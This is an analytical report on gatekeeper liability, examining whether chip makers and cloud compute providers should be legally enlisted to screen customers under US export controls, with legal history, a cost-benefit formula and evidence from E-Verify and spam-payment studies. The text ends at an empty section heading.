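# Gatekeeper liability and the case for enlisting chip and cloud companies in AI oversight

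## The idea of making third parties prevent wrongdoing, and who is in the AI supply chain

Gatekeeper liability imposes a legal penalty on a private party that fails to prevent someone else's misconduct or to take required steps against it. The gatekeeper can stop the misconduct because it controls something the wrongdoer needs, such as a signature, a bank account or a supply of goods. American legal scholars developed the theory in the 1980s with accountants and investment banks in mind. Regulators have since imposed similar duties on technology, oil and drug companies. In the past few years, the United States has begun to apply the approach to firms that make AI chips and firms that rent out compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

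A deal in Indonesia shows the attraction of enlisting chip and cloud companies in AI oversight. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation retold in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The US government did not allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China, but INF Tech rented time from abroad on chips that a company in Jakarta operated, an arrangement Tom's Hardware described as legal. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties to which nobody may ship controlled American goods without a licence. The worry was that a company on the list could rent chips in the same way.

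Suppose a Chinese company rented computing power from a cloud provider and used it to train a model for a weapons programme that US law forbids anyone to assist. American prosecutors could indict the company, but they would struggle to do much more because its staff, offices and money are in China. The cloud provider is easier to reach because it relies on American chips and will want the next generation of them. The US government can make that supply depend on how carefully the provider chooses its customers.

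The legal tool here is export control, a ban on sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. Since October 2022 it has tightened the controls on advanced chips bound for China "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Formally this is ordinary liability, since an exporter who ships without a licence breaks the law itself. But the controls already enlist the exporter as a third party, because the government bans the sale over what the buyer might do with a powerful chip and doesn't object to Nvidia owning one.

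Controls on shipments did not cover rental, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). By August 2026, BIS was examining how Chinese firms did this, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required a license for chips that the supplier knows will go into a data center renting out significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.

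### Gatekeepers, whistleblowers and employers

Direct enforcement punishes the person or firm that commits the misconduct. Third-party enforcement places a duty on somebody else who can stop it. Gilson (1990), writing about lawsuits brought for tactical advantage, called the first approach "ex post direct enforcement" and the second "ex ante indirect enforcement". The two also differ in timing, since a court penalises an abusive litigant once the suit is under way, while a lawyer who declines the case prevents the suit. Gilson turned to lawyers because rules aimed at abusive litigants catch too few of them, whether the test is objective or subjective. He then had to ask whether lawyers would want the job and whether their clients would let them do it.

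The standard definition of a gatekeeper comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) started from people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but who might be able to prevent it. Its examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. Congress was then considering penalties for such employers. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. It supplements the penalties on the wrongdoer. He compared these parties to police officers on the beat, an image he credited to Jeremy Bentham.

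A gatekeeper differs from a whistleblower in having the power to withhold cooperation. A whistleblower passes on information about misconduct and relies on whoever receives it to act, while a gatekeeper can act alone. An accountant who refuses to certify a client's false books is acting as a gatekeeper, and may also act as a whistleblower by telling a regulator that the books are false.

Regulators have not always separated refusing service from raising an alarm. *The New Corporate Gatekeeper* (Henning, 2017) describes how they regulated American corporate lawyers after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a lawyer who finds misconduct to report it up the company's hierarchy. The lawyer may then report it to the SEC but does not have to. The SEC had also proposed a "noisy withdrawal", in which the lawyer would quit and tell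 the commission so. This would have combined the two roles, but the organised bar fought the proposal and the SEC dropped it.

Some scholars would instead ask gatekeepers only to report. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) examines one such proposal, which Gadinis and Mangels modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. Professionals, whom they call "collaborative gatekeepers", would satisfy their duty by reporting suspicious clients to the regulator. This duty would not require them to disrupt anything, and existing gatekeeper liability would still apply. Under Kraakman's definition, a firm that reports a customer but keeps serving it is an informant rather than a gatekeeper. The distinction matters for AI because some plans for cloud companies would only require them to notify the government.

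Employers are also distinct from gatekeepers. American law has traditionally held corporations strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing, which means that the company pays however careful it was (Arlen and Kraakman, *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, 1997). An employer hires the wrongdoer, gives the orders, can dismiss the person and often profits from the offence. A gatekeeper usually has only a contract with an outsider and the option of ending it. A server maker is liable as an employer if its own salesman smuggles chips. If a customer of its customer rents the chips to a weapons laboratory, any liability the server maker bears is as a gatekeeper.

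### Where the term comes from and who already does the job

The vocabulary of gatekeeper liability grew out of securities law, where buyers of shares cannot easily check what the seller tells them. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, Gilson and Kraakman (1984) argued that where such checking is costly, an investment bank with a reputation to lose can vouch for a company that investors do not know. In a separate 1984 article on corporate liability, Kraakman used "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of outsiders whom a listed company needs, including its lawyers, accountants, investment bankers and outside directors. He noted that legislators had used it mostly against wrongdoing in transactions, and less against wrongdoing wholly inside a firm. His 1986 article generalised the argument and set four conditions for imposing such liability.

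Scholars have used the word "gatekeeper" loosely ever since. Partnoy (2001) complained in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* that they were not clear about which gate was being kept or who stood on either side of it. John Coffee, a leading writer on the subject, reserved the term for independent professionals whose consent, approval or rating a company needs for a transaction. A chip seller is a poor fit for that definition because it certifies nothing and does not stake its reputation on its customers' honesty. But it supplies an input that it can withhold, so it fits Kraakman's wider definition well.

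Much of the older literature also assumes that the wrongdoer hires the gatekeeper, which weakens the gatekeeper. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, gave the example of Facebook, which the Federal Trade Commission ordered to have an outside auditor certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, after which Facebook could hire another auditor. Van Loo contrasted this with large firms that regulators require to police their own business partners, as when Facebook has to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers. An app developer that loses access to Facebook may lose its business. AI chip companies resemble the auditor in that they take money from the customers they would have to refuse, but they also resemble Facebook in that many of those customers cannot easily get what they sell elsewhere.

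Three existing duties come up repeatedly in debates about AI. Banks have to identify their customers and report transactions that look like money laundering. Auditors have to certify a listed American company's accounts before it files its annual report. Under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, internet platforms have to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent after receiving notice. None of these firms went into business to catch wrongdoers. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), a paper on the ethics of gatekeeping, makes the same point about accountants, lawyers and bankers, whose work is mainly to sell services for a fee.

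A bank's duty to identify its customers is called know-your-customer, or KYC. Basic KYC requires a firm to verify that customers are who they say they are. Stronger versions also require the firm to find out who owns the customer, or what the customer will do with the service. According to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, American efforts to extend KYC to cloud computing began with an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reporting duties specific to the technology. Cloud providers were to notify the government when foreign customers used computing resources above certain thresholds. Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, and in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described cloud KYC as "in flux".

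### The chain from chip to user

AI reaches its users through a series of suppliers, each of which could in principle refuse to supply the next. Curl and Rozenshtein divide this chain into seven stages. Splitting some of these stages further helps show who can withhold what.

The AI supply chain starts with chip designers. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips, and Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of the design market at 80 to 95 percent. Designers send their plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines supplied only by ASML of the Netherlands. The foundry's customer is the designer, and the finished chips go to the designer or its buyers. A foundry can therefore refuse to manufacture a suspect design, but it can't control who later rents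 the chip.

The next companies in the chain are the chip sellers and server makers, who mount the chips in racks and resell them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China* traces the Jakarta deal sale by sale. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks, with about 72 chips in each, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. A KYC check of names alone would have found nothing against INF Tech, the final customer. An ownership check would have revealed Inspur's link to Aivres, but neither check would have shown what INF Tech planned to compute.

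Indosat is in the fourth position, as a data-center operator or cloud company. It rents out time on its servers, which customers use remotely. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest cloud companies and serve most AI developers. According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the servers only after it had lined up its Shanghai customer. If so, it knew who its main customer would be before the hardware arrived. Nvidia did not need to know this to sell to Aivres.

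The tenant is often a model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or, in this case, INF Tech. It uses compute and data, some bought from specialist suppliers, to train a model. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A model host then runs the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests and get replies. Developers often host their own models, which lets them cut off a customer. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that option, because anyone with suitable hardware can host the model.

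Application companies build products on top of the API, such as a tool that summarises medical records or a chatbot for a bank's customers. The user comes last in the chain and is often the primary wrongdoer, whom the companies further up would have to stop. The wrongdoer can also be one of those companies, such as a developer that trains a forbidden model or a server maker that sells to a blacklisted buyer.

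Several companies hold more than one of these positions. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, draws training data from YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and sells applications under the Gemini name. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend that policymakers regulate by role, regardless of which company performs it. That determines which rules apply to Google Cloud, but gatekeeping also depends on one firm being able to refuse another. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips in Google's data centers, no outside chip or cloud company can refuse. An independent developer that rents from Google has a different problem, because Google would be monitoring a competitor.

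The Jakarta case also shows how long the supply chain can be, with three contracts separating Nvidia from INF Tech. Nvidia and TSMC are few enough for a regulator to watch closely, but a chip is a general-purpose product, and a ban on selling it restricts medical research as much as weapons work. Firms further down the chain deal with the user and can see more of what the user is doing, but there are far more of them, in many more countries.

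## When enlisting a third party is justified

A government can reach Nvidia or a large cloud company far more easily than it can reach a weapons laboratory abroad. That alone is a poor reason to make either firm answer for its customers. Screening costs money, slows down honest buyers and turns some of them away, and the wrongdoer is usually breaking a law that prosecutors could enforce directly. Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other way of enforcing the law. In 1986 he set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduced:

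1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private incentives to police the misconduct are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else is selling.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a firm that screens its customers strains its dealings with the honest ones. A government has reason to enlist a gatekeeper only if direct penalties and private incentives have both proved inadequate. It then matters whether a particular firm can block the wrongdoer and detect the misconduct at an acceptable cost.

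### Why penalties on the wrongdoer can fail

The misconduct has to be serious because governments can often tolerate minor offences. Zittrain compares this to laying flagstones where people already walk across a lawn. If many people break a rule and do little harm, changing the rule may be wiser than forcing a third party to enforce it, but that would not be a sensible response to help with nerve agents.

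The usual way to deter serious offences is a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain. A rational offender compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would make $3 million from a forbidden training run, and prosecutors catch one such company in ten. The fine has to exceed $30 million. But if the company has only $5 million, its expected loss is at most $500,000, and a fine of $300 million would deter it no better than a fine of $5 million.

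Lawyers call an offender who can't pay damages judgment-proof. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of the economic literature, bases the standard case for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs on this problem. An employee who can't pay damages has too little reason to take care, and an employer who isn't liable has little reason to insist on it. The case is stronger the more the harm an employee could do exceeds what the employee owns. If both could pay in full and bargain easily, it would hardly matter which of them the law held liable, because they could shift the cost between themselves by contract.

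The same is largely true of a cloud company and its tenant. The cloud company could make a rich tenant promise to reimburse any penalty the tenant's conduct caused, which would give the tenant good reason to behave. The same promise from a shell company would be worthless, so a cloud company that risked a penalty would have to find out what the shell company was doing.

Firms can also arrange to have no assets worth seizing. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that American companies increasingly did so, for instance by placing their liabilities in subsidiaries with few assets. An early critic, James J. White, replied that the data showed no such increase, as Schwarcz recounts in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*. How common the practice is among ordinary businesses matters less for AI misuse, where a single asset-poor subsidiary with a cloud account could be enough to cause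 harm.

Other offenders have money but are hard to find. Copying music or software on a large scale once took equipment and investment, so large infringers tended to be businesses. Computer networks let friends and strangers copy on a large scale by doing each other small favours. In 1997 Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who willfully shared copyrighted works online without seeking a profit. According to Zittrain, the Act did not bring infringement back down to its pre-network level. The episode is weaker evidence against direct penalties than it first appears, because Congress did not invest comparably in enforcing the new offence. Kraakman's condition refers to *practicable* penalties, and a government that has never paid for proper enforcement doesn't yet know whether direct penalties would have worked.

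Prison can deter people who have no money, and Kraakman's survey cites this as an argument for jailing employees whose firms cannot punish them severely enough. But a government can only imprison people it has in custody, and American police can't arrest the staff of a company in China or of a foreign state laboratory. Prison also won't deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. If an attack does a billion dollars of damage, no fine the attackers could pay would come close to covering it.

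Raising penalties can also discourage legitimate conduct. The Heritage Foundation, discussing how to deter fraud, warned that severe criminal penalties can over-deter when prosecutors and courts make mistakes. Honest people then change what they disclose to stay clear of the law, and vaguer laws make the problem worse. The same could happen to AI researchers. If the penalty for assisting a weapons programme were ruinous and the definition of assistance were loose, a biologist might drop a legitimate vaccine project.

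Many AI harms do not meet this condition. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six categories, including bias in automated decisions, and note that Illinois has enacted a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. If an employer in Chicago uses a biased hiring tool, the state can penalise it directly, because the employer has an address, assets and a reason to care about lawsuits. Making Nvidia responsible for the employer's hiring would add cost for very little gain. Security threats are a better candidate for third-party enforcement because the people behind them are more likely to be anonymous, abroad or indifferent to punishment.

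### When a firm already has reason to be careful

Some firms police their customers even when no law requires it, and where their incentives to do so are strong, a legal duty adds little besides paperwork. A cloud company checks payment details because it loses money when someone rents its servers with a stolen credit card. An investment bank that vouches for a fraudulent company will find it harder to sell the next company to investors. Contracts can have a similar effect, since a client harmed by an auditor's carelessness may be able to sue for negligence.

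Lawsuits and concern for reputation are often weak checks on gatekeepers. American courts often refuse to hear a negligence suit against a gatekeeper when the client company itself took part in the wrong, under a doctrine called *in pari delicto* (Latin for "in equal fault"). Shapira (2024), who writes about the outside advisers that companies hire to help them comply with the law, wants courts to rethink how they apply the doctrine. He also wants them to give shareholders access to documents about these advisers' work, so that shareholders can investigate possible misconduct. Reputation depends on the same kind of access, because a failure does not damage an adviser's reputation if nobody finds out about it.

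Many gatekeepers are also paid by the clients they would have to refuse. A client planning a fraud does not want a strict auditor. Similarly, a customer planning to misuse rented chips wants a cloud company that asks no questions, and may be willing to pay extra for one.

Market pressure is weakest when the victims have no dealings with the firm. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, argue that internet platforms don't have enough commercial reason to police bad actors, contrary to what American courts and legislators have long assumed. Many bad actors are judgment-proof, and platforms make money from the attention that harmful users attract. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the platform's network, whom the platform has no financial reason to protect. Their examples include anonymous users who spread sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and other people.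 A victim who has no account on the site hosting the deepfake can't punish the site by leaving.

Commercial pressure does not always protect a firm's customers. Spier and Van Loo also describe merchants on Amazon who kept selling toys with dangerous levels of lead. The buyers were Amazon's customers, but a parent can't see lead in paint and may never connect a child's illness with a toy. Commercial pressure works best when the people harmed are customers, notice the harm and can trace it to the firm.

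That pressure is weak on a compute provider whose customer is building something dangerous. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta had gone to a weapons laboratory, Indosat would still have received its rent on time. The eventual victims would not have been Indosat's customers, and they would probably never have learned where the computing took place. Compute providers do have some private incentives to check customers, because they want to know that a customer will pay and will not attack their network. Those checks cover the customer's identity, as a public screening duty would, but mostly don't cover what the customer intends to compute.

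A badly designed liability rule can also end private policing that already exists. In 1991 a federal court in New York rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because the judge considered it a passive distributor that did not screen what users uploaded. Four years later a New York state court reached the opposite result for a rival service, Prodigy, treating it as a publisher because it had presented itself as family-friendly and removed objectionable messages. Zittrain recounts that the court acknowledged Prodigy might prefer to become more passive in future.

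Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. This removed the penalty for moderating posts, along with most of the legal pressure to do so. The Prodigy problem would arise for AI if a law punished only those compute providers that had looked at a customer's work and missed something, because the sensible response for a provider would be to stop looking.

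### The conditions as an inequality

The International Center for Law & Economics, writing about Section 230, describes the goal as a mix of direct and collateral enforcement that keeps the total cost of misconduct and enforcement as low as possible. Kraakman's conditions can serve the same goal, and simple arithmetic makes it easier to see how they trade off. The inequality below is this report's formulation and not Kraakman's. A government should enlist a gatekeeper if

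p·s·(1−d)·H > c + (1−p)·f·B

The left side is the expected benefit of screening one customer, and the right side is the expected cost:

- p is the share of customers who would offend despite direct penalties.
- s is the share of those offenders whom the gatekeeper catches.
- d is the displacement rate, the share of blocked offenders who get the same input elsewhere.
- H is the harm that one offender does.
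- c is the cost of screening one customer.
- f is the false-block rate, the share of innocent customers whom the gatekeeper wrongly turns away.
- B is the loss from each wrongly blocked customer.

In this invented example, a compute provider has 2,000 large customers, one of whom would use the service for an attack that does $1 billion of harm, so p is 0.0005. Screening catches 60 percent of offenders, but half of those it catches find another supplier, so it has a 30 percent chance of preventing the attack. Screening all the customers therefore prevents $300 million of expected harm, or $150,000 per customer.

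The provider spends $20,000 on each customer, or $40 million in all. It also wrongly blocks 1 percent of its innocent customers. These roughly 20 firms lose $2 million each, which adds about another $40 million. The total cost is about $40,000 per customer. The benefit is nearly four times that, so the government should enlist the provider.

The answer is sensitive to the displacement rate. If nine in ten blocked offenders could find another supplier, the benefit would fall to $30,000 per customer and the case would fail. The break-even point is a displacement rate of about 0.87. The other assumptions can overturn the result too:

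| Change to the example | Benefit per customer | Cost per customer | Enlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | about $40,000 | Yes |
| Displacement rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | $30,000 | about $40,000 | No |
| One offender in 10,000 customers instead of one in 2,000 | $30,000 | about $40,000 | No |
| False-block rate of 10 percent instead of 1 percent | $150,000 | about $220,000 | No |
| Harm of $100 billion, but one offender in a million customers | $30,000 | about $40,000 | No |

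The last row is a caution about H, because a large enough value can justify almost any duty. If the harm were $100 billion and everything else in the example stayed the same, the provider should screen even if 99 percent of the offenders it blocked went elsewhere. But p and H have to describe the same offence. Far fewer customers would attempt a $100 billion catastrophe than a $1 billion attack, and still fewer could carry it out.

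Direct penalties affect p. If prosecutors got better at catching offenders, fewer customers would offend and screening would have less benefit. Private incentives affect s and c, because the government should count only what a legal duty adds. Suppose the provider would catch half of all offenders without a legal duty and 60 percent with one. The duty then prevents only a sixth as much harm as it would if the provider otherwise caught no one. That reduction in harm is worth $25,000 per customer, which the government should compare with the cost of the extra screening and false blocks.

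The formula understates the benefit by leaving out offenders who never apply because they expect a refusal. It also understates the cost by leaving out what the government spends on supervising the gatekeepers. And it counts a dollar of harm to a bystander as equal to a dollar lost by an honest customer, which some people will reject as unfair.

### How the test differs from the least-cost avoider principle

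Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has an older and simpler idea, the least-cost avoider principle, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a railway can fit a spark guard for less than the neighbouring farmers would spend on moving their haystacks, the railway should pay for the fires. Curl and Rozenshtein include the principle among seven factors that should shape AI rules, and expect rules to work better when lawmakers identify the actor best placed to prevent the harm.

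The least-cost avoider principle suits accidents, where each party is going about lawful business and could take a bit more care. With deliberate wrongdoing, it tends to place liability on the wrongdoer. A company can prevent a forbidden training run by not starting it, which costs society nothing, so the company is the least-cost avoider. But the law already forbids the run, and American prosecutors can't reach the company. Kraakman's conditions support holding the cloud provider liable, even though it would have to spend real money on screening, because a penalty on the provider might prevent the run.

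The two approaches can also lead to different choices of third party. Suppose a small cloud provider could screen each customer for $1,000 because it already knows them well, while a chip seller would have to spend $20,000. The cloud provider looks better on cost alone. But if 98 percent of the offenders it refused could rent from a competitor, its screening would be worth only $6,000 per customer on the figures above and would cost about $21,000, including false blocks. The chip seller would be worth enlisting if it had few competitors and its displacement rate stayed near 50 percent.

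A tort lawyer could reasonably object that a firm whose refusals change nothing hasn't avoided any harm, and so was never the least-cost avoider. A version of the principle that counted only harm actually prevented would come close to Kraakman's test. But displacement seldom comes up in accident cases, because a railway that prevents sparks doesn't cause another railway to emit them. An offender refused by one supplier, however, can look for another. Kraakman wrote in a 1998 survey that success against intentional misconduct depends in large part on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers.

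### Can anyone show that the conditions hold?

In a 2017 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, called gatekeeper liability regimes "difficult if not impossible to justify", at least to policymakers who are wary of new liability. Gatekeeper liability comes on top of penalties for individuals and the firms that employ them, so its supporters have to show that the whole package deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. This depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish. Adding a new duty to existing gatekeeper rules is even harder to justify because the rules interact.

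The objection is strong when applied to compute. Nobody can observe p directly, because an offender who escapes notice looks like any other customer. Measuring d would mean following refused customers to their next supplier, and they have good reason to hide. The worked example uses invented figures because measured ones are so hard to get.

One reply is that direct liability often rests on no better evidence. American prosecutors can charge a company with crimes its employees commit on the job, but Kraakman saw only a weak case for treating this separately from civil liability. A company can't go to prison, the stigma of a conviction makes the total penalty hard to predict, and prosecutions usually cost more than civil suits by government agencies. He concluded that the law should drop criminal liability for companies if nobody could find a plausible justification for it.

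Ordinary employer liability also has gaps. Kraakman's survey describes work by Jennifer Arlen, who showed that strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for misconduct among its staff, because what it finds may help convict it. When managers of a failing company commit fraud to save their jobs, fining the company may do little to stop them. If legislatures required proof that liability works before imposing it, they would have to repeal much existing law.

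This reply is only partly convincing, because a mistaken penalty on wrongdoers falls mainly on them and the firms that employ them, whereas a mistaken screening duty burdens every honest customer from the first day. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence before imposing a screening duty. Despite his own objection, Tuch supported Gadinis and Mangels's proposal that professionals report suspicious clients, and he suggested extending it so that gatekeepers working on the same deal would share information.

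Lawmakers can also act on rough estimates. In the worked example, with everything else held fixed, screening is worthwhile if more than about one customer in 7,500 would offend. An official who thinks the share is between one in 500 and one in 5,000 can therefore act without settling on a number. A rough estimate of displacement is less useful, because rates of 0.5 and 0.9 are both plausible for rented chips and lead to opposite decisions.

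## Power to block misconduct, and the wrongdoer's power to go elsewhere

The third condition for enlisting a gatekeeper is that it can and will stop the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer has other suppliers. Two terms in the inequality depend on this: s, the share of offenders whom the gatekeeper catches, and d, the share of those who then get the same input elsewhere. Both are hard to measure for rented chips. Researchers have had more success measuring them for sellers of counterfeit drugs, who need a bank, and for people who may not legally work in the United States, who need an employer.

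### What a firm needs in order to block someone

A firm can stop a wrongdoer only by withholding something the wrongdoer can't do without. A stationer who refuses to sell paper to a forger barely delays him, because the forger can buy it elsewhere. A bank that closes the card account of an illegal online pharmacy does far more damage, because most of the pharmacy's customers expect to pay by card.

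The firm also needs a signal to distinguish misconduct from lawful use. A shop assistant selling crowbars can't easily tell a burglar from a builder, and without such a signal the shop can only sell to everyone or to no one.

A firm that knows what its customer is doing may still be unable or unwilling to refuse. A contract may oblige the firm to keep serving the customer, the firm may already have handed over the goods, or it may want the money.

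The importance of the input mostly affects d, since a wrongdoer who loses something trivial will soon replace it. The signal and the ability to refuse both affect s, and their effects multiply. For example, a firm that notices 70 percent of offenders and acts on 80 percent of those it notices catches 56 percent of all offenders.

### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman's gatekeepers can withhold their cooperation before taking on a customer or at any point afterwards. Scholars usually credit him with the terms "bouncer", for a gatekeeper that turns customers away at the outset, and "chaperone", for one that watches them through a continuing relationship.

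A shop that checks a buyer's age before selling alcohol is a bouncer, while many of the large firms in Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* are chaperones. American regulators require BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express to monitor independent call centers and debt collectors for deceptive practices. Such firms must write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure any partner that breaks the rules.

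Bouncers are cheaper and less intrusive than chaperones, but they know only what applicants show them. Chaperones can see what customers do. They can also make a bigger threat, because an applicant who fails a check loses only a little time, whereas a customer expelled after two years may lose data, deposits and clients of its own. In the same market, a chaperone's refusals should therefore lead to less displacement than a bouncer's. But a chaperone has been earning money from the customer, so it has more to lose by expelling that customer than a bouncer has by turning an applicant away. A cloud company can play both roles, while a chip seller is mostly a bouncer because its dealings with a buyer may end at delivery.

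### A door check that half of its targets passed

American employers who check new hires through E-Verify, a federal system, act as bouncers using information supplied by the government. The employer enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status. The system compares these with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalized citizens, with immigration records, and usually answers at once. A worker whose details don't match can contest the result, and the employer must dismiss anyone who doesn't resolve the mismatch.

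Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), prepared for the Department of Homeland Security, covers about 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008. It estimates that 6.2 percent involved unauthorized workers and that E-Verify wrongly cleared 54 percent of those workers, mainly because of identity fraud. A worker could pass by presenting convincing documents with the details of a real person who was allowed to work, because the system checked whether the details were genuine but had little means of checking whether they belonged to the worker.

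That puts s at about 0.46. The figure is uncertain because Westat could not observe each worker's true status and had to model it from census data and other sources. Its plausible range for the share wrongly cleared is 37 to 64 percent. The check initially failed to clear only about 0.8 percent of authorized workers, and many of those could correct their records, although the burden fell overwhelmingly on people born abroad.

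Employers' behaviour lowered s further. About 8 percent of those surveyed said they had never dismissed the workers whom the system finally refused to confirm, although they had both the signal and the legal power to act on it.

A rising pass rate can also give a false impression of progress. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that E-Verify immediately confirmed 97.4 percent of new hires in fiscal year 2009, up from 92 percent a few years earlier, but that the system was still vulnerable to identity theft and employer fraud. An impostor who passes adds to the confirmation rate just as an honest worker does, so one can learn almost nothing from the rate about how well the system stops impostors.

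The displacement rate was probably worse. Westat estimated that employers ran no more than 12 percent of the country's new hires through E-Verify. A refused worker who took the next job at random would therefore have had at least an 88 percent chance of landing with an employer that didn't use the system. With s at 0.46 and d at 0.88, screening would have kept about one in 18 unauthorized applicants out of work. The real share was probably lower, because workers can learn which employers check.

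Extending a duty to more firms can't make up for a check that misses many violators. If Congress had made every employer use E-Verify, displacement would have fallen, though some workers would have found jobs off the books. But even with no displacement, the check would have stopped only 46 percent of unauthorized applicants.

### How gatekeeper shopping works

Gatekeeper shopping is a wrongdoer's search for a laxer, corrupt or unregulated supplier after a careful one refuses. It can defeat screening even when every supplier is honest and reasonably competent. Suppose each cloud company catches 60 percent of offenders, independently of the others. An offender who can apply to only one company has a 60 percent chance of being refused. With two companies to try, the chance of being refused by both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The chance of being refused by all falls to 22 percent with three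 companies and 8 percent with five.

The assumption that the companies' checks are independent matters a great deal. If all five check applicants against the same database, a name that fails at one will fail at the others, so an offender gains nothing by trying another company unless they can use another name. Employers using E-Verify were in roughly this position relative to one another.

An offender will keep trying new suppliers as long as the expected gain from the next attempt exceeds its cost. The company from earlier would make $3 million from a forbidden training run, so if it has a 40 percent chance of getting past the next supplier, it can justify spending up to $1.2 million on another attempt. An application form won't deter it, but losing a large deposit and six months' work might.

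Offenders have fewer suppliers to try when there are few substitutes, and high switching costs make each attempt less attractive. A shared refusal list turns one supplier's refusal into everyone's, which in the example restores the chance of blocking the offender to 60 percent. It also means that if one supplier refuses an honest customer by mistake, the others will too. But if even one supplier with plenty of capacity operates outside the jurisdiction and doesn't have to follow the list, offenders can all go there and d approaches 1.

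### Finding the scarce input

Spam advertising is a good test of these limits because spammers need several inputs, each from a different kind of firm. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find which input was hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and followed them to sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They recorded who had registered each site's name and who hosted it, then tried to make purchases.

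Banks authorized 76 of the 120 attempted purchases. When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank sends the money to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa, so the company that issued the researchers' cards could tell them which banks the sellers used. The sellers used only 13 banks, and three of these handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam. The researchers did not buy from every site, so for this figure they assumed that sites in the same sales programme used the same bank. Their repeat purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

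| Input | Concentration among spammers | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted over 10 percent of the web servers | Thousands of hosts, plus millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month, available on demand |
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40 percent of the names | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name in bulk |
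| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served over 95 percent of the goods | Few banks willing to take such customers | Set-up fees, and a wait of days or weeks |

A spammer who lost a name at the Russian registrar could buy another elsewhere for less than a dollar, so concentration alone was a poor reason to pick the registrar as a gatekeeper. The value of d depends on where else spammers could go, which the registrar's market share didn't measure. For the same reason, Nvidia's share of the chip market is only a starting point for judging its power to block anyone.

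The evidence on banks is stronger because the researchers kept ordering from the main sales programmes over the next four months. Many programmes still used the same banks, and most of the others had moved to another of the 13. Only one new bank appeared, taking over payments for three drug programmes. This suggests that few banks were willing to handle these payments.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue cards share a list of foreign banks and decline certain kinds of online payment to them. Investigators would keep the list current by making undercover purchases. They can make a purchase faster than sellers can open a new merchant account, so the list could keep pace with the sellers. The proposal placed the duty on the buyers' banks because pressing the sellers' banks one by one would be slow, and the sales were not clearly illegal in the countries where some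 of those banks operated.

### What happened when the banks cut sellers off

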